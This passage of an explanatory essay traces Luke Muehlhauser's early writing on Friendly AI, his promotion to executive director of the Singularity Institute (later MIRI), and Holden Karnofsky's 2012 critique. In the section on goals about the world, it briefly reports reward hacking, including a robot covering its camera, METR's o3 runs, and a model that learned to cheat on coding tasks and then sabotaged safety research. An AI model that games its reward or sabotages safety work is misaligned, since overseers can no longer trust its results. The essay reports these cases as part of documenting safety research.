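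He co-wrote two chapters for an academic audience in the 2012 Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) reviewed the evidence for and against three claims: human-level AI may well arrive before 2100, vastly superhuman AI would probably follow, and the result could destroy everything people value or benefit them enormously, depending on whether anyone controls it. He wrote the other chapter, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), with Louie Helm, who was the Institute's director of development.

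Muehlhauser and Helm asked readers to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, throughout the universe and forever, whatever moral theory they give it. They considered what the genie would do with several theories and got the same results as in the FAQ. They also cited psychology to show that people don't know their own values, including an experiment in which a faint bad smell made moral judgments harsher. That evidence was weak. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled studies of disgust and moral judgment in 2015 and found a small effect that disappeared once they allowed for unpublished results. Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion that values are hard to specify doesn't depend on the psychology, since the genie examples are enough to support it.

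### "So You Want to Save the World"

In *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), Muehlhauser listed the work needed to address the danger described in the FAQ. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) includes the post among that month's articles, and a discussion of it on the technology forum Hacker News, also titled *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), dates from December 28. He was already executive director by then, so the post can't have helped him get the job.

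Much of the list came from his September 2011 interview with the Institute, where he named several technical problems in a sentence each. He also joked there that the heroes who can save the world are mathematicians, not people with great strength or the power of flight, and the December post opens with the same joke. In the post, he added references for those problems and a long set of strategic questions.

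The 29 questions fall into three groups. Ten are about safe architectures, meaning how to build an AI that people can understand, confine or give a goal to. Seven are about safe goals, or what that goal should be. The other twelve are about strategy, such as how to avoid an arms race, which results are too dangerous to publish, and how to deal with governments.

The post also includes a short argument by the researcher Daniel Dewey that an intelligence explosion is very likely. Dewey's premises were that hardware and software keep improving, that humans are far below the limits of intelligence, and that most AIs would act to become more intelligent. A reader on Hacker News accepted only the first as fact and doubted that becoming more intelligent is a straightforward process. Another replied that any AI with goals has a reason to improve itself. That supports the third premise but doesn't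 resolve the first reader's doubt, because an AI could have a reason to improve itself without being able to do it quickly.

Muehlhauser had also listed this as unsolved, under economic models of self-improving systems. In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought made the question more concrete by asking how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. If AI does the research, progress speeds up when that number is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. They thought the rough data available made a speed-up quite possible.

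### Four of the problems

**Decisions by an AI that can rewrite itself.** Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that works the same way. To approve the successor, it must show that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem stands in the way. Writing $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$", the theorem is:

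$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box P\rightarrow P),\ \text{then } T\vdash P$$

So if $T$ could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if $T$ proves it, then $T$ would prove every statement, including false ones. The AI can safely prove that a successor's proofs are reliable if the successor uses a weaker system, but then each generation's system is weaker than the one before. A commenter on *So You Want to Save the World* described an AI that starts with *n* extra levels of trust in arithmetic and has none left after rewriting itself *n* times.

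In the post, Muehlhauser also passed on a mistaken description of a related puzzle, the "5-and-10 problem", which actually described a different problem. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 reasons, "Suppose I take the $5. I always take the larger sum, so $5 must be more than $10," and therefore takes the $5. Muehlhauser thanked the reader who corrected him. Someone else found the mistake strange because Muehlhauser usually understood his sources well.

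Work on self-trust continues on a small scale. In 2025, Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, presented "Understanding Trust", a project on when an agent would choose not to change how it makes decisions.

**Goals about the world instead of a reward signal.** Reinforcement learning trains an AI to collect reward. A cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera sees no dirt can succeed by covering the camera. Muehlhauser pointed to Dewey's "value learner", which is uncertain about the right goal and learns about it from evidence. It picks the action $a$ that maximizes

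$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $h$ is a possible history of what the AI does and observes, and $U$ is a possible goal. Covering the camera no longer helps, provided $P(U\mid h)$ correctly describes how evidence bears on what people want. Nobody knew how to write that part, and Muehlhauser called Dewey's paper only a first step.

This item on his list has become the most practical. METR's o3 runs were examples of it, and AI companies now test for such cheating, which they call reward hacking. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began, in their tests, to sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained it to do that.

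**Goals that survive a change of world model.** An AI built on eighteenth-century physics might have the goal of supplying houses with caloric, the fluid scientists then believed heat to be. Suppose it discovered that heat is the motion of particles and that caloric doesn't exist. People would switch to warming the houses, but the AI's goal would refer to something missing from its new model, and its design wouldn't specify what to do next. Muehlhauser took the problem from a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc, who called it an ontological crisis and suggested ways of translating a goal between simple models.

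John Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem on it in September 2025. They considered two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and proved that under certain conditions one agent's variables can always be translated into the other's. They didn't show that the things people care about meet those conditions.

**Extrapolating human values.** Muehlhauser told his interviewer that he wanted to eat salty food all day but wished he didn't want to, and he certainly didn't want an AI to supply it. He preferred an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this idea for all of humanity, called "coherent extrapolated volition". The post leaves open how to do the extrapolation, whose values to include, and whether different people's values would converge.

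Muehlhauser and Helm suggested that researchers start looking for human values in the brain's "model-based" system, which plans toward goals. The brain also has a "model-free" system, which repeats whatever worked before. If people choose inconsistently because the two systems compete, the model-based system might contain a consistent set of values that researchers could extract and then extrapolate. Researchers have not found a complete set of values there.

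When asked in the interview for an example of his own progress, Muehlhauser offered a summary of neuroeconomics. He said the brain records how strongly it values each option, not just how it ranks them, and that this avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem, which rules out any fair way of combining people's rankings. But Amartya Sen had shown in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds unless one can also compare those strengths between people.

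Companies mostly skipped extrapolation and trained their models on people's present judgments of which answers are better. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that preferences represent values poorly in any case, and that an AI should follow standards for its role that the people affected could agree on.

In mid-2012, Muehlhauser wrote in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* that the list had clarified the open problems only "to some degree". In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), he admitted that the list was not a technical research agenda. He wanted Yudkowsky to spend two months on a proper one, with $40,000 for other researchers, and to keep much of it secret, as one would the DNA of a dangerous virus. MIRI published an agenda in 2014 that covered several of the same problems. The post containing the list now opens with a warning that it is very out of date.

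### Neural networks

In the September interview, Muehlhauser said a safe AI would probably have to use explicit decision theory instead of "relatively opaque" neural networks, because people must be able to test its decision mechanism mathematically. The leading AI systems today are neural networks, and their developers did not explicitly program their goals.

This doesn't refute him, since he was describing what safety would require, not predicting what companies would build. Interpretability researchers have made the networks less opaque, but not to the standard he had in mind. In March 2025 Anthropic's team traced some of the steps one of its models took to produce its answers, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another approach, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world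 and answers questions but has no goals of its own. It resembles the "Oracle AI" on Muehlhauser's list.

Another of his claims has held up better. He wrote in the FAQ that an AI made from neural networks or reinforcement learning would have no "slot" for a goal, and would end up with a goal that was hard to predict. When a reader protested that designers choose an AI's goals rather than predict them, Muehlhauser replied that with many designs they can't choose. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this a central argument of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes modern AIs as grown, not crafted.

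### Could anyone ban AI research?

When a reader raised the idea of governments banning dangerous AI in 2012, Muehlhauser answered that they couldn't enforce a ban. He said nuclear weapons need rare material and heavy equipment that inspectors can track, while AI research needs only "a few computers". Inspectors also couldn't recognize dangerous code before anyone had built a dangerous AI, he added, and the money and military power at stake would tempt everyone to cheat.

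The remark about computers was fair at the time. The neural network that won that autumn's ImageNet image-recognition contest and started the deep learning boom was trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Training a leading model now takes many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can manufacture.

MIRI now wants an international agreement to halt progress toward superintelligence. In 2020 it reported that the main line of its newer research had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

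Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement on AI in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that monitors every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and forbids training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed. The coalition would control chips much as nuclear treaties control fissile material, so inspectors could enforce the training limit without judging anyone's code.

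Muehlhauser has moved in a similar direction, though less far. In 2023, while at Open Philanthropy, he published tentative ideas for US AI policy, including tracking advanced chips and requiring a license to develop the most capable models.

His other two objections are harder to answer. Better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips, so Scher and colleagues would also prohibit some kinds of AI research. Enforcing that ban would still require telling dangerous work from harmless work. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

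## How did a forum writer become executive director within a year, and what did he change?

### From Los Angeles to Berkeley

Muehlhauser almost didn't apply to the Institute because, while living in Los Angeles, he assumed he wasn't special enough even for an unpaid fellowship, he recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011). Louie Helm, a former visiting fellow, had to persuade him over Skype. Muehlhauser counted nine months from his first contact with the Institute to his appointment as director, so the first contact was in about February 2011, when he had been posting on LessWrong for roughly a month.

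In March, while still an outsider, he posted advice on how the Institute could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals. He explained the style the journals expect and gave four reasons for publishing in them. Some donors would take the Institute more seriously, and it would look more credible in general. Short papers with good references would save its staff from repeatedly answering the same questions. Other researchers might also come to understand the problems and help solve them. He later said the lack of journal articles had been his largest concern about the Institute.

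He moved to the Bay Area in April and soon posted the case against publishing in academic journals. He argued that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts, or the drafts on the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's website, than read the journals. Much of the work on an article comes after a journal accepts it, he wrote, and most of that work is tweaking. Reviewers are also biased against ideas that sound weird, and publication takes between four months and two years. He said academics accept all this because they need tenure, but nobody at the Institute was seeking it.

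These are good reasons for a small group in a hurry to write fewer journal articles. But they don't resolve his March points about credibility and outside researchers, because more blog posts won't reach people who ignore blogs. His favorite example of fast research also supports both blogging and journal publication. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited his blog's readers to work on a hard problem together, and within 37 days 27 people had written 800 comments and Gowers was confident they had solved it. Muehlhauser said that LessWrong's users had made progress on decision theory similarly, though not quite as fast. But Gowers and his collaborators then published their proof in a journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*.

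### The fellowship and the appeal

Besides writing that summer, Muehlhauser worked with Anna Salamon to organize the Rationality Minicamp, a week of classes for over 20 people in a large house in Berkeley. The instructors taught probability theory and how to choose a charity, along with body language and fashion, which Muehlhauser thought "math-heads" sometimes neglect. He also taught at a nine-week Boot Camp.

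Muehlhauser spent over 100 hours on the Institute's first strategic plan, working with everyone in the organization, and the board ratified it. Someone familiar with earlier attempts to write one estimated that they had taken between 400 and 1,800 hours in total. Each time, the people involved gave up because a presentable document still looked too far away. They came away with a shared understanding of the Institute's situation that they found hard to explain to anyone else. Muehlhauser's plan was presentable enough to go on the website. It included moving the rationality training into a separate organization, which became the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012.

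In August, Yudkowsky asked LessWrong's readers to help pay for Muehlhauser. He wrote that the Institute "desperately needs someone who is not me" to write material based on cognitive science, someone energetic who could also speak to popular audiences. He guessed that anyone who had been reading LessWrong for the last few months had just thought of Muehlhauser. He asked donors to add a note such as "Yay for Luke!" to their checks. The Institute was running a fundraiser that doubled every donation until August 31, and had so far received $31,000 of its $125,000 goal. In the September interview on MIRI's website, the interviewer put the final total at $250,000, but neither he nor Muehlhauser said how much of it came from donations with such notes.

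The board hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow and Helm as director of development on September 1. About two months later it made Muehlhauser executive director. Within hours he asked LessWrong's users for questions, in a post dated November 7 UTC (the evening of November 6 in Berkeley).

### Why the Institute chose him

Michael Anissimov, who conducted the September interview, told Muehlhauser that he had come to the Institute's attention by gaining over 10,000 karma very quickly. A vote for a post in LessWrong's main section was worth ten points then, so this was roughly a thousand votes. He may not have had all of them by the time Helm called.

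The fellows program seems to have rewarded the same kind of success. In 2012 a commenter who knew its internal point system recalled that it was "all about getting karma on LW or writing conference papers". Fellows got no points for improving the organization, and the only administrative work that earned points was cleaning the house or giving people rides. The commenter was replying to someone who remembered the program as a way to find people for useful roles, including replacements for the existing managers. The point system counts against that account, since it gave fellows no reason to show they could manage anything.

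In his appeal, Yudkowsky listed what Muehlhauser could do as an employee: write papers and LessWrong posts, report on the unsolved problems of Friendly AI, continue the metaethics sequence, and give talks at universities and technology companies. The appeal is strong evidence about why the Institute hired Muehlhauser in September, but much weaker evidence about why he became executive director in November, because Yudkowsky didn't mention a management role.

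The top job opened because Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, was launching a personalized medicine company. Vassar kept his title but gave up his salary, as he had suggested some months earlier. Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows program, had also left for a business opportunity at the end of the summer. Muehlhauser said he was promoted because the Institute needed somebody to run it and he was the favorite choice.

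The Institute had few alternatives to Muehlhauser. It had eight full-time staff, and Yudkowsky, the best known, did not want the job. He wrote in 2012 that he had known he couldn't run the organization, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. He added that the Institute had had enough money to take risks like "paying Luke to stay on for a while", well before anyone knew Muehlhauser would become director. This account fits the appeal and suggests that Muehlhauser's work inside the Institute mattered a good deal, since the board had watched him finish a plan that others had abandoned.

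Muehlhauser had no management experience and was uneasy about the prospect of taking the job. One LessWrong user said very few established organizations would have handed control to an untrained intern with almost no outside status. The user also noted that Muehlhauser was very tall and had good hair, which he said generally helps. He thought the Institute had made the right choice.

### Questions for the new director

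LessWrong users had doubts, and Muehlhauser answered some of them on video. JoshuaZ asked whether it would look bad to have a director who had recently been an intern. Muehlhauser replied that the Institute didn't make people "pay their dues" and put them wherever they could do the most good. This defended the promotion but didn't address how it would look to outsiders. Wedrifid asked whether the staff changes were a sign of instability. Muehlhauser went through the changes one by one and said he was excited about the direction of the organization, but admitted that his own move had left the research team short-staffed.

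A user called quartz asked what he would do about the Institute's "perceived and actual" lack of rigor. Muehlhauser first took the question to be about journals and explained why he had changed his mind about them. But quartz wanted a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within fifteen years, one comparable to Judea Pearl's *Causality*. Muehlhauser said he would love to see one, provided it didn't explain how to build dangerous systems.

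He also said that the conceptual work was finished for 30 to 40 unwritten papers. But when another user asked what a mathematician as good as Terence Tao could work on, Muehlhauser read out questions from his September interview and said that the Institute still lacked the people and money to explain them in full technical detail. A mathematician who wanted to start on the central problems therefore had very little to read.

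Muehlhauser described the job in *High impact interview 1*, which he gave to the careers charity 80,000 Hours in early 2012. He had worked an average of 61 hours a week since September and was managing more than 80 projects. He often worried that something he was doing to reduce existential risk might actually be increasing it. He said funding was the main thing holding the Institute back. He said the most important hires would be about nine mathematicians, each as gifted as the young John Conway, to work with Yudkowsky. He thought such a team might cost as little as $5 million a year, about ten times what the whole Institute had been spending.

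### Karnofsky's critique

The most important outside assessment of the Institute came from Karnofsky at GiveWell, which had just started to consider causes outside areas such as international aid. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained to LessWrong on May 11 why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. Much of the post is about AI. For example, he thought people could build AI as a "tool" that displays its conclusions, like Google Maps, instead of an "agent" that acts on them. He also concluded that the Institute was not the kind of organization donors should bet on.

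Another LessWrong user reposted that part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* so that it could be discussed separately. Karnofsky's complaints there were mostly about competence. The Institute existed partly to warn people about AI, yet he had never found a clear answer to his main objections in its huge output. He thought more impressive people would have endorsed the Institute if its claims were as important as it believed and it argued them well. Its supporters pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he gathered from their talks that both disagreed with its specific views.

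Karnofsky also thought the Institute avoided tests of its own ability. Without the feedback a business gets from customers, a charity can go on for years without learning whether it is doing well. He suggested that the Institute try to achieve something outsiders would recognize, such as a harmless invention with commercial value. This mattered because many people around the Institute seemed to believe they were unusually rational. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the author can play. He expected people who overrated their own rationality to blame disagreement on other people's failings and to hire those who already shared their views.

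He added that the staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and little on the theory of Friendly AI. He was also bothered that someone had stolen $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. The theft pointed to a serious failure in hiring or financial controls.

Karnofsky was kinder about the new leaders, Muehlhauser and Helm. He thought they were a step forward because they cared about transparency and about testing their own rationality, and he said some improvement wouldn't surprise him. But they hadn't been in charge long enough for him to judge them by results, so he judged the organization by its record.

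Muehlhauser saw a draft of Karnofsky's post and commented that its complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky printed the comment at the top of the post and counted it in the Institute's favor. A reader of the reposted version said that Muehlhauser had already agreed with most of the organizational criticism before Karnofsky wrote it.

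### "Nonprofits for Dummies"

Muehlhauser responded with a long comment comparing the Institute before September 2011 with the Institute in May 2012. Before, it had no working donor database, no strategic plan and no records of its staff's daily work. It rarely tracked project costs and ignored its accountant's recommendations. By May 2012, it had the database and the plan, published monthly progress reports, and was looking for a good bookkeeper. It had moved its money into fewer bank accounts, which three or four people checked regularly. It had also won court judgments for much of the stolen money (he dated the theft to 2010) and was pursuing the rest. He said these changes brought the Institute only to a "basic" level of function.

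Muehlhauser shared the credit with a colleague named Amy, who had joined in December 2009. She had already set up a real board with monthly meetings, started monthly financial reports and helped cancel programs that cost more than they were worth.

Yudkowsky commented that the improvements had required more funding than the Institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He thought the Institute had lacked ordinary good sense rather than money. He said most of the fixes had cost very little and many were "literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". He had no management background, but he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he became director and phoned the Institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He admitted that as an intern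 in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable asking anyone to donate to the Institute.

Muehlhauser was applying the research routine from his LessWrong posts to bookkeeping. But reading the advice can't have been enough, because Yudkowsky had read the same beginner's guide in 2000, when he was founding the Institute. Someone also had to carry it out. After they talked, Muehlhauser reported that some of the mistakes he had thought Yudkowsky could have avoided now seemed harder to foresee, or not mistakes at all.

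Commenters disagreed about how bad the Institute's history looked. One who knew other small charities said it was normal, because most of them muddle along like this for years before they become professional. Another worried that if the Institute had ignored standard, easily found advice on running a charity, it might also be ignoring basic things when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Muehlhauser's reforms, such as a donor database, couldn't settle that concern because they had no bearing on whether the Institute's theories of AI were right.

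His own research drew criticism too. He had boasted that the Institute would have more peer-reviewed work coming in 2012 than in all its previous years combined, though the earlier total was small and he had argued that journals were mostly a waste of time. He alone had a dozen papers in progress, with remote collaborators putting in most of the hours. One reader objected that universities give that much support only to top researchers, and usually after a breakthrough. Another called him "a textbook writer at heart". Muehlhauser didn't really dispute this. He said his papers barely counted as original research because they mostly summarized and clarified other people's ideas, and that new insights into Friendly AI would probably have to come from someone else. The Institute kept trying to hire such people, but two more had turned it down in the previous three weeks.

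### The longer reply

In July, Muehlhauser answered the critique point by point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). Karnofsky had hoped his post would lead to one of three results: someone would change his mind, the Institute would improve, or its supporters would take their money elsewhere. Muehlhauser said the Institute was already improving. He also agreed that its arguments were often vague, and pointed to his FAQ and other introductions to the subject as attempts to fix this.

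Muehlhauser argued that reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it. It already had donors, public attention and skilled people, and it had learned how to run a charity whose cause sounds to many people like science fiction or an apocalyptic religion. He admitted that a new organization could start without the Institute's bad reputation. One skeptic summed up his reply as "yes we are bad but we will improve", according to a reader who had shown it to some skeptics.

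Karnofsky was not persuaded either. Muehlhauser had mainly compared the Institute with other groups working on existential risk, especially Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Karnofsky thought donors should compare it with every charity that asks for money, and that an organization with a broader mission should have a more impressive team. This was reasonable advice for donors choosing among all causes, but it was less relevant to people who had already decided that AI risk mattered most. Muehlhauser had addressed his reply to people who cared greatly about existential risk.

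The theft came up again, and a reader's friend who was studying accounting said he would never give to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser replied that an audit required a bookkeeper first, and that both cost money. Finding an accounting firm to do the work for free was around number 27 on his "urgent to-do list". Yudkowsky explained that the board had reported the theft even though it expected donors to punish the Institute for doing so, partly because embezzlers tend to move from one charity to the next until somebody prosecutes. By then Muehlhauser was wondering whether so much openness was wise. He suggested that supporters mostly give because they feel warmly about a charity, and that every further detail is one more thing they might dislike.

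### After 2012

Muehlhauser then narrowed the Institute's work. It handed over its rationality training, sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and concentrated on mathematical research. According to notes of an October 2013 strategy conversation with Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy, 2013), Yudkowsky said that Muehlhauser, Helm and Malo Bourgon ran the administration and organized the research workshops. Muehlhauser added fundraising experiments, outreach and recruiting to the list. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook at first. More than a year earlier, Muehlhauser had proposed that Yudkowsky describe these problems.

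Muehlhauser stepped down in the spring of 2015 and was succeeded by Nate Soares, whom MIRI had hired as a researcher the year before. Muehlhauser became a research analyst at GiveWell, working for Karnofsky on the project that became Open Philanthropy. There he wrote a long report on which creatures might be conscious. He later took charge of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance and policy, and he still held that role when the organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.
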